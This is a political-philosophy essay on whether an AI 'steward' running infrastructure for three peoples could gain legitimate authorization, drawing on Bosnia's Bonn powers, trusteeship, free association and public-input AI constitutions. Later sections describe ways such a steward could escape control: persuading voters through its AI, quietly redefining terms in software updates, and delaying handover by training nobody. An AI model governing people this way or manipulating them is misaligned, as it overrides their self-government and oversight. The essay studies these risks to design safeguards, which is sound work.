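The Dayton peace agreement ended Bosnia's war in 1995 and divided the country into two largely self-governing "entities", the Federation, where most Bosniaks and Croats live, and the Serb-dominated Republika Srpska. The parties asked for an international High Representative to monitor and interpret the civilian side of the agreement. Their request did not include the power to legislate. That power came two years later, when the Peace Implementation Council, an informal group of 55 states and organizations, met in Bonn and welcomed the High Representative's intention to make binding decisions. The resulting "Bonn powers" allow him to impose laws and dismiss officials.

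Bart Szewczyk notes in a 2010 paper for the European Union Institute for Security Studies that two years after the war Bosnia still had no common passport, currency, flag or car registration plates, because representatives of each of the three main groups could veto any decision. Within months of that point, the High Representative had imposed a citizenship law, a flag and designs for the banknotes. One of his aides admitted, "we don't know what we can't do."

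The legality of the powers is unsettled. Szewczyk says the UN Security Council endorsed them. Pepić (2025), in *Bonn Voyage*, replies that the Council only "welcomed" or "reaffirmed" the Bonn conclusions, which does not amount to authorization. Either way, the people of Bosnia didn't authorize the powers, or even their own constitution, which was an annex to the peace agreement.

The office made 29 decisions in 1998, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, a University of Notre Dame database. The total was nearly 900 by January 2010 and almost 1,000 by late 2025, so about nine in ten decisions date from the first twelve years or so. They range from arrangements for an airport to changes in the entities' constitutions. *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers* (BiH Dayton Project, 2022), a brief against the office, counts 105 such constitutional amendments and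 says that the office had punished hundreds of people without trial. The office has dismissed officials including a president of Republika Srpska and a member of the state presidency.

### The Venice Commission's verdict

In 2004 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked its advisers on constitutional law, the Venice Commission, whether all this was compatible with European standards. The Commission's *Opinion on the Constitutional Situation in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2005) credits the High Representatives with decisions "generally taken in the best interest of the country", which established freedom of movement, helped refugees to return, and brought in reforms that the deadlocked parliaments would not have passed.

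The commission nevertheless called the power to impose laws "fundamentally incompatible" with democracy and with Bosnia's sovereignty. The High Representative answered to foreign governments, not to the people he legislated for. The Constitutional Court could strike down the content of an imposed law, but it did not ask whether he had been justified in imposing it. People he dismissed had no appeal and could not hold public office until he lifted the ban. The president of Republika Srpska gave the commission's visitors a file of more than 60 dismissals of politicians from his entity. Most dismissals were for failing to cooperate with the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, and the commission thought they had serious grounds but objected that no independent body checked them.

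The commission classed the powers as emergency powers, which have to end when the emergency does, and called for a gradual phase-out. Until then, it said, independent lawyers should approve any decision that affected an individual's rights. In his *Speech by the High Representative and European Union Special Representative, Paddy Ashdown*, Ashdown told Bosnia's parliament that he agreed with the commission's conclusions.

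The commission's most useful observation for judging stewards is that Bosnian politicians had little reason to make painful compromises and take the blame for them, because they knew the High Representative could decide for them if they failed to agree. The commission feared that he was creating a "dependency culture". A's legislators could learn to depend on the steward in the same way if it corrected every unfair list of power cuts.

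The deadlock began before the powers, however, so they can't be its original cause. It also continued after their heaviest use ended. Szewczyk blames the vetoes that the peace agreement gave each group, and thinks the High Representative's decisions relieved the resulting pressure. Perhaps both explanations are right, and the vetoes caused the deadlock while the decisions made it easier to live with.

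Some of the imposed laws also turned out badly. In 2004 Ashdown imposed new electoral rules on the divided city of Mostar. The Constitutional Court struck part of them down in 2010, nobody agreed on a replacement, and the city went twelve years without municipal elections.

### Bosnia in 2026

The supervising governments announced in 2006 that they would close the office within a year. Eight months later they reversed the decision, and in 2008 they set five objectives and two conditions that Bosnia had to meet before the office could close. In October 2026 the office told the Security Council that there had been no progress on them, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*.

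Christian Schmidt, the High Representative since 2021, resigned in May 2026. He gave personal reasons, but media reports said that Washington wanted him gone, partly because he had raised concerns about an American-backed gas pipeline (European Western Balkans, *Who will succeed Christian Schmidt as the High Representative in BiH?*, 2026). The governments on the Council's steering board choose his successor, and Bosnia has no seat on it. They missed their deadline of 14 July. Washington and Rome wanted an Italian diplomat, while Berlin and Paris wanted a French one (Mondo, *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu*). Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, has been acting High Representative since 1 July. In early December he said he would stay until the governments agreed on a successor (N1, *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*).

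Crishock's powers are narrower than Schmidt's were. He may use them only if someone threatens earlier decisions or the peace agreement, and only with the steering board's explicit backing (Adi Ćerimagić, European Western Balkans, 2026). Reformers had wanted roughly this restraint for twenty years. But it came from a bargain between the US and European governments, which could undo it.

RTV Slon's *Uoči sjednice UN-a* (2026) reports that the government of Republika Srpska wants the office closed and all the laws it imposed annulled. Milorad Dodik, the entity's dominant politician, calls the office the instrument of a "de facto foreign protectorate," as quoted in N1's *OHR upozorio na opasan scenarij u BiH*. Dodik clashed repeatedly with Schmidt and has an obvious interest in weakening the office. Crishock accuses the entity's authorities of obstruction that is leading to a de facto separation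 from Bosnia. Both may be right, since a politician can use a fair complaint about foreign rule to cover a plan to break up the country.

Good results did not produce general support in Bosnia. When the Venice Commission's delegation visited in 2004, people in the Federation generally agreed that the powers had been indispensable, while attitudes in Republika Srpska ranged from critical to strongly hostile. Even in the Federation, support was largely for what the powers had achieved, which Easton calls specific support, and it later weakened. Ilanković writes in *The Legacy of Christian Schmidt* (2026) that Schmidt's use of the powers provoked opposition across ethnic lines.

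### Can foreign rulers win acceptance?

The sociologist Michael Hechter is more hopeful about foreign rule. In *Alien Rule* (2013), he argues that people resist foreign rulers more because they usually govern badly than because they are foreign. He thinks people can come to accept foreign rulers as legitimate if they supply goods such as order and honest administration and distribute them fairly.

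Hechter's best comparison is between two Japanese colonies, Taiwan from 1895 and Korea from 1910. Both remained under Japanese rule until 1945, but nationalist resistance was stronger in Korea. Hechter and his co-authors attribute the difference partly to local elites, who had more to gain from cooperating in Taiwan, and partly to fairer government there. This suggests that people weren't resisting only because their rulers were foreign.

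He also cites medieval Genoa. Its leading families were fighting each other, and from the 1190s the city hired a governor from elsewhere, called a *podestà*, usually for a year. An outsider was useful because he belonged to no faction. The Genoese examined his conduct before he left and could fine him.

The Genoese case is persuasive evidence that a people may sensibly prefer an outsider for a job. Every side in this debate can accept that, but it doesn't establish a steward's legitimacy. The Genoese chose the foreigner who governed them, set his terms and could replace him, so he was their agent on Stilz's account and almost any other.

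Taiwan is a more relevant case, because the Taiwanese did not choose Japanese rule. But their weak resistance does not show that they affirmed it. People may keep quiet because they are afraid, because their leaders have been bought off, or because they see no chance of winning, and Japan had crushed armed resistance in Taiwan with great violence in the early years of its rule. Between 1921 and 1934, Taiwanese campaigners sent Tokyo fifteen petitions for a parliament of their own. They worked within the law and mostly did not demand independence, so evidently some people who accepted Japanese rule in Hechter's sense still wanted to make their own laws. Later fondness for the Japanese period is also hard to interpret, because the Chinese Nationalist government that followed killed thousands of people when it put down an uprising in 1947.

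Other evidence suggests that acceptance of foreign rule is unusual. In *Occupational Hazards* (2004), the political scientist David Edelstein studied military occupations since 1815 and found that they failed more often than they succeeded. He attributes the successes in Germany and Japan after 1945 to unusual circumstances, above all a shared fear of the Soviet Union. But he measured whether occupiers achieved their goals, so his result counts against Hechter only indirectly.

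Hechter also asks a different question from the philosophers. He calls a foreign ruler legitimate when the ruled accept it, and he explains when they will. Stilz could agree with all his findings and add that acceptance gives a right to rule only if people form it freely and regard the institutions as partly theirs. She already allows, in her example of Hawaii, that this can happen. Hechter adds a reason to think that fairness makes it more likely.

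### Did the trustees leave, and did supervision make them?

Almost every trustee eventually gave up power, but it is much less clear that trusteeship contributed to this. Ordinary colonies provide a rough comparison. French Togoland and French Cameroon, both trust territories, became independent in 1960, as did most of France's African colonies. Australia ran the trust territory of New Guinea together with neighboring Papua, which was an Australian possession, and the two became independent as one country in 1975. If the Trusteeship Council had sped up Australia's withdrawal, we might expect New Guinea to have become independent first. A defender of the Council could reply that its reports and debates helped discredit colonial rule everywhere, in which case the ordinary colonies benefited too and the comparison understates the Council's influence.

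Deadlines for ending outside rule seem to have worked better than conditions. When the UN placed Somaliland under Italian trusteeship in 1950, it set a limit of ten years, and Italy left on time, in 1960. In Bosnia, the governments that supervise the High Representative also decide whether Bosnia has met their conditions for closing the office, and it is still open eighteen years after they set them. But trustees may agree to deadlines mainly where they already expect to leave, so the deadline could reflect their willingness to leave rather than cause it.

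Supervisors were better at finding out what trustees were doing than at making them obey. The League of Nations and the UN Trusteeship Council could do little but publish and recommend, so the people most affected could often get a hearing and still see the trustee carry on as before. Parliament could legislate for the East India Company, and it changed a good deal about how the Company behaved. This is a reason to doubt that published audits would restrain a steward of advanced AI unless somebody had the power to act on them.

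These cases can't settle whether a just trustee wrongs the people it governs, because that is a moral question and because no trustee here was just for long enough to serve as an example. We also can't separate the effects of outside rule from the conditions that led to it. Bosnia and East Timor had just been through wars, and we don't know how either would have fared with no international administration, or with one that its people had designed. The cases are too few and differ too much in size, century and purpose to support a statistical estimate, and the rulers wrote many of the surviving records.

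The earlier trustees also needed local cooperation, which an automated steward may not need. The East India Company lost India after thousands of its Indian soldiers rebelled. Earlier trustees eventually left, but this is therefore only weak evidence that a steward would.

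## What kind of representation would supply the missing authorization?

The peoples who depend on an automated steward can't count on a mutiny to remove it, so any control they have must come from the terms of the arrangement. On Stilz's account, a vote or a signature matters only as evidence that people affirm the steward's rule. But if nobody asks them, the steward can assume that they do. A good procedure for asking would also give them something to affirm, by letting them decide part of what the steward does.

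### Five tests

No philosopher in this debate offers a checklist for authorizing a steward. The five tests below are an inference from their arguments.

1. Each people has its own say. This comes from Stilz's Franco-Libyan referendum, in which every Libyan could vote no and still lose.
2. People form their opinions freely. Stilz thinks a match between institutions and people's will is valuable only if people formed their judgments freely, and Renzo doubts votes cast by people whose values a colonizer has replaced by force.
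3. The people can set terms. Ypi objects to political associations whose terms one side dictates, and a people that may only say yes or no to a finished contract has had little part in writing it.
4. The people keeps control after the grant. On Renzo's account, a people's decisions stop being its own once an outsider makes them and it has no right to overrule him.
5. The people can withdraw the grant at a bearable cost. Stilz holds that even people who freely accept a monarch need some way to revoke his authority.

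Control and withdrawal are easy to confuse. Parents have control over a school if they can vote out its board, and they can withdraw from it if they can send their child to a different school. Many parents have only one of these powers, and either has some value without the other.

A steward that fails one of these tests doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. According to Stilz, Hawaiians came to affirm a government that at first failed nearly all of these tests. But a steward that fails several will need other evidence that people accept its rule, and it shouldn't be the only judge of that evidence.

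### Asking the public

Developers already consult the public. The best-documented attempt is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles that the model uses to choose between possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how members of the public were able to write one.

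The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

The researchers chose among these statements using a score that rewards agreement across groups. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, then multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other. If 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.38, so a statement that one group dislikes scores poorly even if most participants like it. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, the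 number in Anthropic's own constitution. The cutoff was 0.723, equivalent to roughly 85 percent agreement in both groups.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did equally well at language and mathematics. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they warn that their sample was small and not global.

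*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers that, but it groups participants by how they vote, not by whether they belong to A, B or C. If the steward drew a sample of 1,002 adults from the three peoples in proportion to population, it would get about 919 from A, 77 from B and 6 from C. The software would almost certainly not treat six people as a group, so C's distinctive opinions would be averaged into those of larger groups.

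Consultation also leaves the decisions with the developer. Anthropic and its partner chose the question, moderated the answers and set the cutoff, and the participants could not make the company use the result. Abiri (2026), a law professor, develops this complaint in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. He praises the new 79-page constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its seriousness, but objects that it neither mentions the 2023 experiment nor uses its lessons. The constitution also ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of business customers and users, and it doesn't cover some specialized models, including those for the US military. Abiri argues that openness about how a company decides is not democratic authorization, since people who can see how decisions are made still can't change them.

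That distinction seems right. Abiri is less convincing when he uses the experiment as proof that democratic input works. It did produce a different constitution, but a thousand survey participants aren't a democratic body, and Americans have no more right than a company to write the rules for B. Abiri says AI lacks a political community with the authority to decide its principles. If Stilz is right, several communities need that authority, each for itself.

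Some developers now say similar things. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United Nations in September that San Francisco laboratories shouldn't make the most important decisions alone.

### A seat on the board

A steward could go further and give the peoples seats on the body that runs it. Anthropic has a trust whose members hold no stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Such a trust might restrain a greedy board, but it doesn't give the people of A, B or C any part in choosing the trustees.

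Suppose instead that the steward's board has nine members and that A, B and C choose one each. The other six can outvote those three on everything. If the peoples chose the whole board, someone would have to decide how to divide the seats. Dividing twelve seats in proportion to population would give A eleven, B one and C none. Giving each people one seat would let B and C, with 5.4 million adults between them, outvote A, with 60 million.

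Directors also can't represent people the way legislators do, because company law generally requires them to serve the company and keep its secrets. If C's director learned that the steward planned to move C's clinics down the list of power cuts, she might break the law by telling C's council. Germany gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of its largest companies, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, has an extra vote to break ties.

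Board seats are still worth having because directors see plans before they take effect and can ask awkward questions about them. But a seat gives a people only a minority vote on decisions that someone else controls.

### One vote for everybody

The steward might prefer to ask all 65.4 million adults at once. If 60 percent of A's adults say yes and every adult in B and C says no, the yes side wins with 36 million votes, or 55 percent.

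Requiring a bigger majority doesn't help much. Under a two-thirds rule, A could still carry the vote alone if 73 percent of its adults agreed. B and C together make up about 8 percent of the voters, so even if they were unanimous, they could block the steward only if approval required nearly 92 percent of the vote. C alone could block it only if approval required more than 99 percent, and at that threshold a few hundred thousand objectors in A could block it too.

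A can also lose even when most of its adults vote no. If the other 46 percent vote yes, along with everyone in B and C, the yes side wins with 33 million votes. If the steward let every adult in the world vote, A would have only about 1 percent of the electorate, not much more than C's share when only A, B and C vote.

In 1972 Denmark voted to join the European Community. About 70 percent of Greenland's voters said no, but their votes were counted together with Denmark's, so Greenland joined too. The Faroe Islands, which already had home rule, stayed out. Greenland got home rule in 1979, held its own referendum in 1982, and left in 1985.

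Defenders of a single vote can appeal to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. The steward's rules affect people in A, B and C, so on this principle all of them should vote on the rules. Stilz rejects the principle with an example from Robert Nozick. Four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

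She thinks some decisions belong to groups too. Harvard turned down 35,315 applicants in 2016. They outnumbered its students and faculty, so if they had been given a vote on admissions, they would presumably have admitted themselves. If the Navajo Nation chose to teach in Navajo, English teachers and textbook salesmen might lose work, but the choice would still belong to the Navajo. So before we can say who should vote on a decision, we have to know whose decision it is, and the all-affected principle doesn't determine that.

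Stilz thinks decision makers must consider everyone whose important interests are at stake. But a vote may protect those interests poorly. In an example she takes from the political theorist Robert Goodin, factories in Peru pollute Bolivia. Peruvians outnumber Bolivians three to one, so in a joint vote on pollution limits they might choose to keep polluting. An international commission that heard both sides and allowed appeals might protect the Bolivians better. C's patients would be in much the same position as the Bolivians if A's voters could decide when C's clinics lose power.

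Her case isn't complete, because equal votes also express people's equal standing, and she leaves open whether that could justify global democracy. Someone who cares about equal standing could complain that, if the three peoples each have one say, an adult in C counts for 150 times as much as an adult in A. The complaint has little force while each people decides only its own affairs, because C's say then decides nothing for A. It has more force on matters that the peoples can't separate, such as how to divide a power shortage among them.

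### Consent by governments

Governments can use a treaty to authorize a state or an international body as steward, but a company would need a contract. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that Iran's oil agreement with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was not a treaty, because the other party was a company rather than a state.

A treaty would give A a say, and A's government could bargain over the terms and appoint officials to enforce them. A's ability to withdraw would depend heavily on the drafting, because a treaty with no exit clause could leave A's people with no lawful way out. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a state generally can't leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

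Governments sign treaties, however, and C has no government that other states recognize. B has one, but nobody elected it. If B's people freely support their government and can replace it, its signature can count as theirs. Otherwise its authority to sign should be much narrower than international law makes it. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that letting any ruler borrow money and sell resources in his country's name makes seizing power more attractive. A steward that treated B's rulers as entitled to sign anything would strengthen that incentive.

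Suppose the members of a housing cooperative can't meet for a year, and an acting manager runs the building without their approval. He may pay the electricity bill and repair the roof, but he may not sell the building or lease out the ground floor for thirty years. By the same reasoning, B's government may sign a short contract for electricity and epidemic warnings, which protect basic rights, as long as a later government can end it. It can't authorize a thirty-year term on the people's behalf, a clause that overrides future laws, or searches of medical records that could help it find dissidents. This limit has a drawback for B's people, since a steward that can count on only two years will probably charge more and build less.

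A worldwide treaty looks unlikely for now. Reporter.gr, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Canada's prime minister has proposed a global body for technological stability, and that the leaders of Norway and Finland want a global system of oversight. But the United States opposes any such scheme. The governments pressing hardest for controls mostly use AI systems built by foreign companies.

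### What the UN's AI bodies can decide

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created two bodies for AI, but neither can authorize a steward. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments, companies and other groups meet for up to two days a year. Both deal only with civilian uses of AI.

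Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting produced a summary by its two chairs. Before the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, its chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and form of AI governance. The Assembly may decide whether to continue either body when it reviews its wider digital agreement in September 2027.

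IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that the Dialogue gives every government an equal seat, so it does better than the White House accord on participation. But this gives B's unelected rulers the same standing as A's legislature and leaves C's council without a seat to represent its people. The panel could be more useful if its reports covered systems like the steward's, because C's council would then have a source of information that doesn't depend on the steward. But the panel's job is to summarize research, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a steward or give it orders.

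### Free association

A people can already hand some functions to an outsider and still govern itself. The General Assembly's Resolution 1541 of 1960 sets the conditions for one such arrangement, free association. The people must choose it voluntarily, through "informed and democratic processes". They write their own constitution without outside interference and keep "the freedom to modify the status of that territory". These conditions come close to the five tests, but the resolution concerns association with an independent state, so extending it to a company is an inference.

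The Cook Islands have been in free association with New Zealand since 1965. Voters elected an assembly in an election observed by the UN, and the assembly accepted the arrangement. The islands govern themselves, their people are New Zealand citizens, and New Zealand helps with defense and foreign affairs. The islands can end the arrangement without New Zealand's consent, but two-thirds of their parliament and two-thirds of their voters must agree.

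The Cook Islands have the right to leave, but independence would put in doubt the citizenship that islanders share with New Zealanders, and far more of them live in New Zealand than on the islands. In February 2025 the islands' government signed a partnership agreement with China without what New Zealand considered adequate consultation, and a few months later New Zealand halted NZ$18.2 million of funding. New Zealand was entitled to decide how to spend its own money, and the islands were still free to leave. But a steward that controls the power supply could put far more pressure on a people than New Zealand did, also without affecting their legal right to leave.

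Palau took much longer to agree. Its constitution banned nuclear weapons unless 75 percent of voters approved them, and the United States wanted military rights that conflicted with the ban. Between 1983 and 1990 Palauans voted on a compact of free association seven times. A majority voted yes each time, but never the required 75 percent. In 1992 they amended the constitution so that a simple majority would be enough, and in 1993 the compact passed with 68 percent. It took effect the next year, when the trusteeship ended.

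Palauans had clearly set a condition, and it held for a decade against the most powerful country in the world. But the United States was also governing Palau as trustee and paying most of its bills, and it could keep asking until it got the answer it wanted. Palau was violent in the 1980s, and attackers firebombed the homes of some of the compact's opponents. The eighth vote may show that Palauans had come to support the compact, or that they were tired of voting on it. A people that has changed its mind should be able to call a new ballot without the steward also being able to call one whenever it loses.

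The steward would find it hard to copy one part of free association, the option of getting help elsewhere. The Cook Islands could replace New Zealand's help with another country's, though probably on worse terms, but A, B and C have nobody except the steward to turn to.

### Reserved matters and the consent of C

Free association settles relations between a people and an outsider. C lives inside A's borders, so it also needs protection from A. One solution is to reserve some matters to each people, so that neither the steward nor another people can decide them.

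The Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking part of Finland with about 30,000 people, have such an arrangement. Finland's parliament can't change the islands' autonomy law without the consent of their own parliament. If Finland signs a treaty on a matter under Åland's authority, the relevant part takes effect there only if Åland's parliament agrees. When Finland voted to join the European Union in 1994, Åland held a separate referendum. If C had these powers, A's legislature could approve the steward for everyone else without approving it for C.

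If C is an Indigenous people, the 2007 UN declaration sets a further standard. A state must consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent to measures that may affect them. Consent is free if nobody has coerced or manipulated the people, prior if it comes before the measure begins, and informed if they understand what they are agreeing to. Governments have often read this as a duty to seek consent, while many Indigenous organizations read it as a right to refuse.

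In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a middle position. It held that Suriname had to consult the Saramaka people about development on their land and obtain their consent for large projects with a major impact. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery, so they weren't the land's first inhabitants, but the court gave them the same protection as Indigenous peoples. The ruling helps C's case even if its ancestors arrived late.

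A case from Norway shows why consent has to come first. In 2021 its Supreme Court ruled that two wind farms on the Fosen peninsula violated the right of Sami reindeer herders to practice their culture. The turbines were already running, and they stayed on while the herders negotiated compensation until 2024. If the steward connects every clinic before consulting C's council, the council will be negotiating over a system that is already in place.

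Reserved matters need careful limits, because in a shortage every building that keeps its power leaves less for the others. If C's council could exempt all of C from cuts, it would be deciding for A. The council should therefore decide which buildings in C lose power first, but not how much of the shortage C bears.

| Arrangement | Does each people have its own say? | Can it set terms? | Does it keep control? | Can it withdraw? |
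|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Only if the steward asks each people separately | It can suggest them | No | No |
| Board seats | Only if each people chooses a director | Seldom | Slightly, as a minority | It can give up its seat, but the steward still governs |
| One vote for everybody | No | No, voters say yes or no | No | Only if the combined majority agrees |
| Treaty | States do, but C doesn't | Yes, if its government has something to bargain with | Through its government | If the treaty allows it |
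| Free association | Yes | Yes | Over its own affairs | In law, though perhaps at a high price |
| Reserved matters | Yes, on those matters | Yes, on those matters | Yes, on those matters | It can overrule the steward but still needs the system |

These verdicts assume that the steward sets up each arrangement honestly. Free association and reserved matters do best, and the three peoples could combine them.

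### When the steward can talk to every voter

The table leaves out free opinion because any of the six arrangements could pass or fail that test. The test would be especially hard to pass if the steward's AI also talked to voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI has become in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

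The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

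This could reverse a close vote. Suppose 55 percent of C's 400,000 adults would reject the steward and 45 percent would accept it. If a quarter of the opponents then discuss the vote with the steward's AI, and 48 percent of those change sides, the steward wins with just under 52 percent. This example probably overstates the danger, since a survey answer is easier to change than a vote and some people would have changed their minds anyway. The participants had also volunteered for a study, and people don't usually spend 14 minutes on an argument about electricity policy.

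Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's persuasive effect faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again five to ten months later. So if C voted twice, ten months apart, and the steward had to win both times, a single round of persuasion probably wouldn't be enough. Two votes would offer less protection against an AI that C's households talked to every week.

The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A steward could accept the same limits whenever its AI discussed the steward, though enforcing them would require access to the AI's conversations. These limits wouldn't make the AI truthful. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims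 from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

Giving both campaigns the same AI wouldn't remove the problem, because the supplier can decide which positions the AI will argue for and how well. If the steward supplied it, the steward would be equipping its own opponents. The "no" campaign in C would need a system from someone else, or enough money and time to reach voters without one.

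### An arrangement for A, B and C

The three peoples could combine free association with reserved matters along the following lines.

- The steward signs a separate agreement with each people and goes on running the system. Purely technical matters, such as voltage, stay with its engineers.
- Each people decides its own matters, including the order of power cuts within its share of a shortage, the medical records that the system may search and the websites that it may block.
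- One delegate from each people sits on a joint council that decides how to divide shortages and what outbreak data to exchange. Changes need all three votes. Until the delegates agree on something better, each people loses power in proportion to its normal use.
- Each people votes separately, and twice, ten months apart, in ballots that an impartial body runs. C's council must consent before A's legislature approves anything that affects C.
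- B's government may sign a two-year contract in the meantime, without access to medical records. It can renew the contract, but the renewals don't count as the people's authorization.
- Each full agreement lapses after ten years unless the people renews it. If one lapses, the steward must keep the service running while that people decides who should control the system.

Stilz's theory allows some compulsion in the design. She thinks self-determining peoples may have to join global institutions when their cooperation is essential to basic justice, as with climate change. Sharing data on a dangerous epidemic probably qualifies, so C could decide how to collect the data but not whether to warn its neighbors.

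Requiring unanimity on the joint council lets the 400,000 adults of C block a change that 65 million others want. The proportional rule limits the harm from this, but C could still hold out for a favor in return. Majority voting would be worse for C, since A and B could agree to make C bear every shortage.

A short contract keeps the lights on for B's people and avoids locking them in, but if their government never allows a free ballot, the contract could be renewed for decades without their having a real say. The steward could refuse to renew, but that would punish the population for something its rulers did.

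The steward also has to agree to all this. A can bargain because it is a large market. B and C have much less to offer, so they would do better to negotiate alongside A, as long as A doesn't trade away their demands to improve its own terms.

After signing, the steward would still control the software. It could follow C's list exactly while an update quietly changed how the system defines a clinic. Independent auditors could compare the list with the actual cuts, but they'd need access to the system and somebody with the power to act on their findings. C might have to rely on A's courts, which could fine the steward if it had property in A, or on the courts of the steward's home country.

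The most serious weakness is the right to withdraw. None of the three peoples can build a substitute, and the right means little if leaving would shut down the hospitals. The agreements could require the steward to train local operators, publish what another supplier would need to connect to the grid, and pay for a basic backup that keeps hospitals and water pumps running. Leaving would then be easier, but still hard. That makes the power to overrule the steward more important, much as residents who can't change their river can still elect the board that manages it. But if the steward ignored C's instructions and C had no backup, the council would have to either accept this or turn off its own clinics.

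## May a steward act without authorization in an emergency, and for how long?

A steward might ignore C's instructions because following them would be dangerous. Suppose a computer worm starts shutting down hospital equipment in A, B and C at three in the morning. The steward can stop it within an hour by cutting every clinic in C off from the internet. Under C's agreement, only its council can make that decision, and the council won't meet until nine. Few people would want the steward to wait. It is less obvious what the steward may do the next day, or six months later if it says the danger hasn't passed.

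Some developers think AI as a whole is creating an emergency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He doesn't conclude that his company may govern anyone, but a steward could use the same premises to argue that the danger is too close, and legislatures too slow, to wait for consent.

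### Deferring a claim without ending it

Stilz accepts part of this argument. She told Morales-Gálvez that claims to self-determination are "defeasible", meaning that weightier reasons can defeat them. If giving a minority autonomy would probably lead to civil war, ethnic conflict or human rights violations, the state may refuse. But refusing only defers the minority's claim, and the state may have to redraw its political boundaries once things are calmer.

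If the police take your van to rescue flood victims, you can't demand it back while people are still on their roofs. But the van is still yours, and the police can't keep it just because it turned out to be useful. Similarly, a steward that overrides C's council must return the decision to C, with C still able to make it, and can't require C to prove again that it is a people.

The exception is narrow because, in Stilz's examples, the disaster would come from granting the claim. The steward must therefore show that letting the council decide about the clinics' connections would make the danger from the worm worse, not just that the worm is dangerous. The worm does not justify taking over the list of power cuts.

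Stilz also thinks foreign rule can be "provisionally legitimate" over a people that can't yet maintain institutions that protect basic rights, if that rule aims to end as quickly as possible. She suggests ending it in stages. The people first governs some local matters, while a state or an international authority stands ready to intervene against abuses. If that goes well, the people gets more powers, perhaps up to full statehood. Where past exploitation caused the incapacity, the former colonial power may owe the people material help.

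Her benchmarks measure whether a people will protect rights, and A's legislature presumably meets them already. A, B and C lack engineers and equipment. The UN General Assembly in 1960 would not have accepted that as a reason for delay, and the steward controls how fast they get both. A benchmark such as "C has 40 trained operators" would therefore let the steward stay in control longer by training nobody. If the steward misses the target, an outsider should do the training at the steward's expense, and the handover date should stand.

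### What an occupying army may change

The law of military occupation is the fullest set of rules for temporary government without consent. As Chehtman (2013) explains in *Occupation Courts, Jus ad Bellum, and Non-State Actors*, an army occupies an area when it has effective control there. Under Article 43 of the Hague Regulations, the occupier must restore public order and safety as far as it can, while respecting the existing laws "unless absolutely prevented". It may make laws to protect its own forces, to repeal rules that conflict with the law of war, and to serve the civilian population. Local courts often keep operating alongside the occupier's military courts. In the First World War, Belgian courts under German occupation still issued judgments in the name of their king.

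The drafters made keeping order a duty because they feared that an occupant might let the territory fall into chaos, according to the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, whom Chehtman quotes. A steward that has disconnected C's clinics has a similar duty, and can't neglect them once the worm is gone from its own servers.

The rules of occupation are the same for lawful and unlawful occupants, and an army that claims to be liberating people gets no extra powers. This is a useful model for stewards because a steward's good intentions wouldn't widen what it may do, and it could accept the limits without admitting that it had gained control wrongfully.

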